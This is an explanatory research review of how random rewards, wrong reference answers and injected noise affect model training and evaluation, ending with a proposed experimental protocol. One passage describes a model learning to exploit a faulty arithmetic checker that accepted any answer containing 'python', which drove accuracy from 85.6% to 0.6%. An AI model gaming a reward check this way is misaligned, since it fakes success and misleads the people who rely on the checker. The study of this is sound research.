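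*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up to *Spurious Rewards* by the same group, reports that an irrelevant prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 accuracy by 19.4 points over the default prompt, without any training.

Newer evidence shows the effect isn't limited to Qwen. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) used random rewards to train an intermediate version of OLMo-2 on "questions" made of random tokens. When these came with an instruction to solve the maths problem and write the answer in a set form, held-out accuracy rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% in 500 steps. Without the instruction, the outcome was sharply different. The same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

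These training questions contained no maths, so the model can't have learned to solve anything new from them, and none were familiar enough to prompt a memorised answer. The training more likely made the model readier to use what it already knew, including how to follow the instruction. The result also seems to depend on the model version and the prompt, so the earlier failures with OLMo2 and Llama may not apply to those whole model families.

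In the first version of their abstract, Shao and colleagues left open how random rewards produce gains on Qwen. By February 2026, they had revised it to give clipping as the main explanation and to warn that large gains of this kind may not reflect a real improvement in capability.

### Training on wrong reference answers

Random rewards are an extreme case of label corruption. In practice, some reference answers are wrong, and two 2026 studies seem to disagree about how much these errors matter.

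In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) began with the "incorrect" answers that Shao and colleagues had used. In a sample of 20, eight were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checker had failed to recognise the same answer in a different form. Zhu and Kang rechecked the whole set with GPT-5 Pro, a symbolic checker and a second language model, and read samples by hand. They removed 16.4% of the set, which left 12,769 problems whose reference answers were wrong.

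Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on this set gave a MATH-500 score 9.0 points lower than training on correct answers. The gap in Shao and colleagues' experiment was 5.0 points, so the hidden right answers may account for part of the difference. Wrong answers also did no better than the format reward, a control that teaches the model only to box its answer, so any gain from wrong answers could have come from learning the format.

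The damage grew with the share of wrong answers, from 1.5 points at 10% to almost 10 points at 100%. Zhu and Kang also tried five versions of GRPO with improvements such as adaptive clipping and corrections for biased rewards. With half the answers wrong, the best of them did about as well as plain GRPO and more than three points worse than training on clean data. The corrections assume that errors are random and occur at a known rate, but these errors depended on the question.

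Random reference answers did the most harm. When Zhu and Kang gave each problem a random whole number from 1 to 1,000 as its answer, the model ended 6.7 to 27.8 points below its starting accuracy. This control differs from a random reward, which right and wrong answers are equally likely to receive. A random reference answer is fixed and nearly always wrong, so the few rewards it produces go to mistakes.

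Human errors in training data also reduced accuracy. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and corrected 372 of them. Across five models, training on the original examples gave 5 to 12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected versions.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports much greater tolerance of wrong answers. Qwen models kept their gains in maths and science when up to 70% of the reference answers were wrong. Llama models in the same subjects, and Qwen models on graph puzzles, got worse once half the answers were wrong.

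### Why the two studies disagree

Both studies used wrong answers that a model produced, so the kind of noise explains less of their disagreement than one might expect. Their designs differ in other ways.

| | Zhu and Kang | Rahman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | Qwen2.5-Math-7B's own, rechecked | The trained model's most frequent wrong answer |
| Highest share wrong | 100% | 90% |
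| Training problems | Those that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had answered wrongly, for the fully wrong set | Those the model solved in 1 to 15 of 16 attempts |
| Main models | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen and Llama, mostly 1.5 to 3 billion weights |
| Yardstick | Loss compared with clean data | Whether the model still improves |

The disagreement probably comes mostly from what the loss is compared with. With half the answers wrong, Zhu and Kang measured a loss of a little over three points. Shao and colleagues had gained 29.1 points from correct answers with the same model and largely the same settings. Losing three of those 29 points is a real harm, but the model still keeps about nine tenths of its gain. At moderate levels of corruption, the two studies may be describing much the same result.

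Rahman and colleagues' tolerant models also needed very few correct answers. Qwen did almost as well in maths and science with eight training problems as with 2,048. When 70% of 2,048 answers are wrong, about 614 are still right, far more than eight. A high corruption rate does limited damage if enough correct examples remain, as with Rolnick and colleagues' randomly labelled digits, but Zhu and Kang's fully corrupted set had no correct examples.

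Llama behaved differently because it fitted the wrong answers. Its reward during training was nearly the same at every level of corruption, so it was learning to repeat the reference answer, right or wrong. With only eight problems, Llama3.2-3B-Instruct came close to its maximum reward after 55 steps, while Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302. Llama's reasoning often didn't support its final answer, which suggests the model had memorised it.

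Rahman and colleagues then showed that pretraining was a cause of this difference. They trained a basic Llama model on another 52 billion tokens of maths text and on worked solutions with full reasoning. After that, it improved even when 70% of the answers were wrong. Training on the worked solutions alone was not enough at this level of corruption.

Gupta and Joshi attribute many of the conflicts in this literature to whether the model can learn to exploit an error. Random errors mostly slow learning, but an error the model can learn to trigger can ruin it. In one experiment they describe, a checker for arithmetic problems also accepted any answer containing the word "python", and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. Yet when Shao and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B only for using that word, its MATH-500 accuracy rose by at least as much as with the Python prompt. Using the word replaced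 solving the problems in the first experiment, but in the second it happened to accompany a good habit.

### Choosing the baseline, the models and the test

The 74% figure for random rewards depends heavily on the prompt used to test the untrained model. The table shows the figure recalculated with better baseline prompts, assuming that the irrelevant prompt's 19.4-point gain starts from the same 49.4% accuracy and that the trained models would stay at 70.8% and 78.5%.

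| Prompt for the untrained model | Baseline | Gain, random rewards | Gain, correct rewards | Share reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 49.4% | 21.4 points | 29.1 points | 74% |
| Announcing Python | 64.4% | 6.4 points | 14.1 points | 45% |
| Irrelevant text | 68.8% | 2.0 points | 9.7 points | 21% |

The trained models might also do better with a different prompt, so the lower shares are rough estimates. Even so, most of the apparent gain from random rewards could be achieved without training, while correct rewards added a gain that neither prompt did. A study that uses this control should search for the best prompt before training and include a format reward to measure how much of the gain comes from presentation.

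A study should run the random-reward control on several model families, and on more than one version of each, because OLMo-2 has given opposite results in different experiments. It should also repeat its runs, because in training without clipping, accuracy rose or fell by chance alone.

Finally, the test questions have to be newer than the model. Competitions supply good ones, but only a few dozen a year, which is too few to measure a difference of two or three points. Generated problems are unlimited and certainly new, but they cover a narrower range of skills. Using both would make it easier to tell whether a random reward failed because the questions are new or because the task is different.

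## What can a noise-injection control rule out, and what can it not?

If plain training with random noise scores as well as a robust method, reaching that score doesn't require telling right labels from wrong ones. If it scores worse, we can conclude only that this noise, injected at this strength and in this place, was not enough to produce the gain. Both conclusions depend on a fair comparison, which is hard to arrange because adding noise does more than hide labels. It can act as a general regulariser, and with some optimisers it slows learning.

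### What each result means

If a robust method raises accuracy late in training from 60% to 80% and a noise control reaches 79%, the method may still be selective. Baek and colleagues found, for example, that sharpness-aware minimisation reweights examples but gets only a tenth of its gain from doing so.

Equal scores can also come from different mechanisms. Training with the method and the noise together can test for this. If both work by preventing the same late memorisation, the combination should score little more than 80%. If it reaches 86%, each probably does something that the other doesn't. Pengfei Chen and colleagues found that SLN improved methods that select examples or correct labels, which suggests that its benefit only partly overlaps with theirs. The test doesn't work when accuracy is already close to what clean labels would give, because neither treatment can then add much.

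If a noise-injection control reproduces half of a method's gain, that doesn't show that half of the gain comes from lost label information. Early stopping might reproduce 70% of the same gain. The two shares would then add up to 120%, because both controls prevent some of the same memorisation.

If the noise control reaches only 62%, that is evidence against Gaussian noise as the explanation, but other ways of restraining a network also don't depend on which labels are wrong. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Bae and colleagues, resetting the network to a checkpoint reproduced more than half of every robust method's gain. A failed noise control therefore doesn't prove that the method works by selection. To test that, the experimenter has to remove the selection from the method, for example by shuffling the weights it assigns to examples.

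### Noise strength and unequal tuning

When a robust method injects its own noise, as LIMIT with sampling does, the control can use the same noise strength. Most robust methods inject no noise, so the experimenter has to try a range of strengths.

The same σ can also mean very different amounts of noise. If each of the 128 images in a batch gets its own draw with σ = 1, averaging reduces the standard deviation of the noise on the batch gradient to about 0.09. If the experimenter instead adds one draw to the averaged gradient, the standard deviation stays at 1. If a paper reports σ but not the procedure, the noise strength is uncertain by a factor of about 11.

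Unequal tuning can change which method ranks first. Herde, Lührs and colleagues (2025), in *crowd-hpo*, studied methods that learn from the conflicting labels of several crowd workers. On a set of news articles, the method that came first with default settings fell to fifth after tuning, and the one in ninth place rose to first. They reviewed 15 earlier comparisons of such methods and found none that tuned the settings systematically on noisy validation labels. Their work doesn't cover noise controls, but a control with one arbitrary σ is untuned in the same way as a method with default settings.

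Tuning on the test set adds a further advantage unrelated to the method itself. Suppose 32 settings are equally good and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point. The best of the 32 will score about two points above the average, while a control run at a single setting gets no such advantage. Choosing settings on separate validation data removes this chance advantage from the test score, although the more thoroughly tuned method can still end up with better settings.

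### Noise that helps for other reasons

Injected noise is sometimes a useful regulariser even when every label is correct. According to the documentation of Optax, a library of optimisers, gradient noise can reduce both training error and generalisation error in very deep networks. If such noise matches a robust method, the reason may not be that both lose label information.

Running the control on clean labels gives a rough check of how much of the gain comes from ordinary regularisation, since there are no wrong labels for the noise to hide. If noise adds 3 points of accuracy on clean labels and 12 points when 40% of labels are wrong, ordinary regularisation could account for about 3 of the 12. But the two effects may not be additive, and some regularisation helps only when the network has wrong labels to memorise. In the LIMIT experiments, the Gaussian control lowered accuracy on clean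 labels, so it showed no general benefit at that noise strength.

### How Adam turns noise into a lower learning rate

Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, set out how the optimiser chooses the step for each weight. It keeps a running average of the gradient, m, and a running average of the squared gradient, v, called the second moment:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

step = α × m̂/√v̂

g is the current gradient and α is the learning rate. The hats mark averages corrected for starting at zero. The usual settings are β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, so v changes much more slowly than m. The full formula also adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero.

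Now add independent noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ to g. The noise cancels out of m on average. It doesn't cancel out of v, because squares are never negative, and the average of (g + noise)² is the average of g² plus σ². On average, the part of the step that follows the true gradient becomes approximately

step = α × m̂/√(v̂ + σ²)

where m̂ and v̂ are the values without noise. The table applies this formula to three weights with σ = 0.01.

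| Typical gradient on the weight, √v̂ | Denominator with noise | Step along the true gradient, compared with no noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1005 | 99.5% |
| 0.01 | 0.0141 | 71% |
| 0.001 | 0.01005 | 10% |

The noise hardly affects the weight with large gradients but cuts learning on the weight with small gradients by 90%. Kingma and Ba intended Adam to behave this way. When the ratio of m̂ to √v̂ is small, the direction of the gradient is uncertain, so a shorter step is safer. In a noise control, however, the experimenter creates that uncertainty by injecting the noise.

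The noise also moves the weights at random. With β₁ = 0.9, averaging leaves noise of about 0.23σ in m̂. If σ is much larger than the gradients, the denominator is close to σ, so the random part of each step is about 0.23α however large σ is. Tripling σ then cuts the useful movement to a third without changing the random movement. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) has no such denominator, so tripling σ triples the random movement and leaves the useful movement unchanged. Strong noise under Adam therefore largely amounts to slower training, which can by itself delay memorisation.

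Tang, Shpilevskiy and Lécuyer (2023), in *DP-AdamBC*, measured this effect in differentially private training. On a text classification task, the noise variance dominated v̂, so Adam behaved almost exactly like SGD with momentum (a running average of past gradients) and a particular learning-rate schedule. They also showed that changing the overall learning rate cannot restore Adam's normal behaviour, because different weights need different corrections.

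One of their experiments is a useful model for label-noise research. They added a constant to Adam's denominator without adding noise, and retuned the learning rate for each constant. Performance fell as the constant grew, so the change to the denominator was harmful even without noise. They corrected for this change by subtracting the known noise variance from v̂, which raised test accuracy by up to 3.5 points. *DP-MacAdam* (2026) adapts this correction to a clipping threshold that changes during training.

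Tang and colleagues studied privacy, not corrupted labels. With wrong labels, the smaller steps that hurt their models could help, which may be why parameter-gradient noise did so well late in training in the BERT experiment of Wu and colleagues. Four versions of Adam would separate the two effects:

| | Normal denominator | Enlarged denominator |
|---|---|---|
| **No noise in m** | Plain Adam | Smaller steps only |
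| **Noise in m** | Noise only | The usual noise control |

This design is a proposal based on an experiment by Tang and colleagues. It is easy to build, because an experimenter who doesn't need to protect privacy can compute both the clean and the noisy gradient. To test smaller steps alone, the experimenter uses the clean gradient for m and the noisy one for v. To test noise alone, the experimenter does the reverse. If smaller steps alone reproduced most of a control's benefit, hiding labels would have contributed little.

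The experimenter could instead use SGD for every run. Optax provides a version with built-in noise, but its default settings reduce the noise's standard deviation from 0.1 at the start to about 0.008 after 10,000 steps. A control with these settings would have little noise left when memorisation is at its worst, so the experimenter has to switch off the decay.

### How much five runs can settle

Even a well-designed control may leave the answer open if its results vary widely. In LIMIT's test on MNIST with 80% wrong labels, the Gaussian control averaged 1.9 points less than plain cross-entropy. With five runs per method and standard deviations of 8.3 and 1.0, the standard error of this difference is

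√(1.0²/5 + 8.3²/5) ≈ 3.7 points

The difference between the control and plain training is only half a standard error, so it is unclear which is better. With so few runs, a 95% confidence interval extends about 2.75 standard errors in each direction, from the control being 12 points worse to 8 points better. As a share of LIMIT's 10.5-point gain, the interval is −116% to 80%.

LIMIT's 12.4-point lead over the control is easier to establish. If LIMIT's own spread is negligible, the lead is about 3.3 standard errors, and a difference this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. The interval for the lead is still wide, from 2 to 23 points. The experiment therefore supports the claim that LIMIT outperformed this noise control, but it doesn't show whether the noise helped a little, did nothing or did harm. The evidence is firmer with 10,000 training images, where LIMIT with sampling led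 the same control by almost six standard errors.

These calculations assume that results follow a bell curve, and a single failed run could break that assumption. Publishing the result of every run would allow a test that doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution. For example, if all five LIMIT runs beat all five control runs, the probability of that ordering by chance would be 1 in 252.

With the spread observed here, a difference would have to be about 14 points for five runs per method to have an 80% chance of detecting it. That is more than LIMIT's whole gain. Having the same chance of detecting a real difference of 1.9 points would take about 150 runs per method, or about six if better tuning reduced the control's standard deviation to one point. It therefore makes sense to tune a control that sometimes fails completely before adding more runs.

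A claim that the control matches the method also requires an interval. Two scores can be statistically indistinguishable only because both are imprecise. It is more informative to set a threshold for a match beforehand, such as a share of at least 80%, and run enough repetitions for the whole interval to lie above it.

### Choosing settings when the validation labels are wrong

A fair sweep needs validation data, but *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) notes that typically only a validation set with noisy labels is available, since cleaning one would take manual work.

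Noisy validation labels can still identify the best classifier. Under uniform corruption at rate η with k classes, a classifier with clean accuracy a matches the noisy labels at a rate of

η/(k − 1) + a × (1 − ηk/(k − 1))

Noisy accuracy rises with clean accuracy as long as the second bracket is positive. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) proves more generally that the classifier with the highest accuracy on noisy labels also has the highest accuracy on clean ones, provided that corruption depends only on the true class and each class's most common label is the correct one.

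The proof concerns the whole data distribution, but a real validation set is a finite sample. With ten classes and 40% uniform corruption, a 10-point difference in clean accuracy shrinks to 5.6 points on the noisy labels. At 80% corruption, it shrinks to 1.1 points. At that level, for a classifier with 90% clean accuracy, LIMIT's validation set of 12,000 images would give a standard error of about 0.36 points on the noisy labels, equivalent to 3.2 points of clean accuracy. Comparing two classifiers on the same images is more precise because they agree on most of them. If they disagree on 5%, the standard error of the difference is equivalent to about one point of clean accuracy, which is still too large for choosing among settings that perform almost equally well.

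The guarantee also fails when mistakes depend on the image, because the validation labels contain the same mistakes as the training labels, and a network that has learned them scores higher. Herde and colleagues cite earlier findings that standard validation can be misleading when label errors are systematic and concentrated in one part of the data. A small set of carefully checked labels would show whether this is happening.

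*Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) handles the problem by reporting peak accuracy, late accuracy, and test accuracy at the epoch with the best noisy validation score. Only the third describes what an engineer without clean labels could achieve by stopping early. If a method's peak is high but its validation-selected score is low, training produced a good network, but choosing the epoch by noisy validation score didn't find it.

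### Tracking what the network memorises

Test accuracy on clean examples is the usual measure of robustness, according to the survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), but neither it nor overall training accuracy shows how a method reached its score. If 40% of the labels are wrong, a network that fits 95% of the right labels and none of the wrong ones matches 57% of its training labels, and so does a network that fits 75% of the right labels and 30% of the wrong ones.

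Recording accuracy separately on the wrong and right labels distinguishes these networks. If noise lowers accuracy on the wrong labels and leaves it high on the right ones, its effect is selective. If both fall together, it has slowed all learning. For methods that discard examples, the survey also defines label precision, the share of kept labels that are right, and label recall, the share of all right labels that are kept. In the earlier case of 1,000 examples with 400 wrong labels, the selector that dropped 300 wrong and 100 right ones has a precision and a recall of 83%. Dropping 400 at random gives about 60% for both.

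These measures require knowing which labels are wrong, which nobody knows for real datasets. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Track Memorization* (Forouzesh, Sedghi and Thiran, 2022) develops a substitute based on the observation that an accurate network is slow to learn a new wrong label. When trained on a single picture of a deer labelled as a cat, a network with 95% test accuracy took 99 steps to memorise the label. A network with 58% test accuracy, which had trained on half-corrupted data, took two steps.

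Their measure, susceptibility, turns this into a routine check:

1. Take a batch of images and give them random labels.
2. Make a copy of the network and train it on this batch for one step.
3. Record how much the loss on the batch falls, then discard the copy.
4. Repeat this throughout training and average the results.

A large fall means that the network memorises easily. Across many kinds of network trained on CIFAR-10 with 50% label corruption, susceptibility correlated with accuracy on the wrong training labels (correlation 0.88). Forouzesh and colleagues then selected networks with low susceptibility and high overall training accuracy. These averaged 76.2% accuracy on the test set, compared with 77.9% for networks chosen with full knowledge of which labels were wrong.

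Forouzesh and colleagues point out that the result of the test step depends on its learning rate. Under Adam, injected noise enlarges the denominator of the update. If the copy uses the control's own optimiser, its test step is therefore smaller, and the network seems more resistant than it is. Every copy should take the same plain gradient step, with the same learning rate and no noise.

### A stronger test

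The steps below are a proposal that draws on the problems above, and not an established procedure.

1. **Train every competing explanation.** The comparison needs plain training, the robust method, and a separate control for noise on the weight gradient, on the logit gradient and on the labels. If the optimiser is Adam, the best of the three controls also needs the versions with smaller steps only and with noise only.

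2. **Sweep the noise strength.** For noise on the logit gradient, seven values of σ from 0.01 to 10, each about three times the last, run from almost no effect to noise far larger than any gradient. The other placements need ranges of their own. Accuracy should peak somewhere inside the range, and if it is highest at one end, the range is too narrow. A control that scores far below plain training at its best strength points to a fault in the tuning.

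3. **Give every version the same tuning.** Seven noise strengths and four learning rates make 28 settings. Plain training should also get 28, spread over learning rate, batch size and weight decay, and so should the robust method. All of them should use the same noisy validation set. The best strength for peak accuracy may differ from the best one for late accuracy, so the experimenter should choose separately for each.

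4. **Repeat the chosen settings with new random seeds.** Ten runs are a reasonable start, with the same data splits for every version so that differences between splits cancel out. The paper should list every result.

5. **Record right and wrong training labels separately at every epoch.** On data whose true labels are unknown, susceptibility can take the place of accuracy on the wrong labels.

6. **Report peak, late and validation-selected accuracy.** The share of gain reproduced should come with an interval for each of the three.

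7. **Use several kinds of corruption, and clean labels as well.** Clean labels reveal the cost or general benefit of the noise. Uniform corruption makes the results comparable with earlier work, and instance-dependent corruption tests whether they hold for more realistic mistakes.

Two existing benchmarks suit the last step. Islam and colleagues offer an option to keep only the degraded images that every classifier in their pool labelled correctly before degradation. Any disagreement among the classifiers then comes from the degradation, so an experimenter can vary its cause and severity directly.

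In *Beyond Synthetic Noise*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2020) collected wrongly labelled images from web searches and had three to five people check each one. They replaced correctly labelled images in two standard datasets with these, at ten rates from 0% to 80%, and made matching versions with uniform corruption. This lets an experimenter change the type of error while keeping the rate fixed. Many of the wrongly labelled web images show something outside the dataset's classes, so they have no correct label for the network to recover, but accuracy on their wrong labels still measures memorisation. Jiang and colleagues warn that a tiny change in synthetic corruption can lead to contradictory findings, which is a good reason not to rely on a single way of corrupting labels.

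With Adam, the proposal involves seven versions of training. Each needs 28 tuning runs and 10 final runs, for a total of 266 runs for one dataset and one kind of corruption, or 1,064 for four kinds. That is feasible for a small network on MNIST or CIFAR-10. Larger images require a lot of compute, but there is precedent, since Jiang and colleagues ran thousands of experiments that used hundreds of thousands of GPU hours. A smaller version could run the full sweep on a small dataset and test only the strongest control on a large one, using a shorter sweep there because the best noise strength may change.
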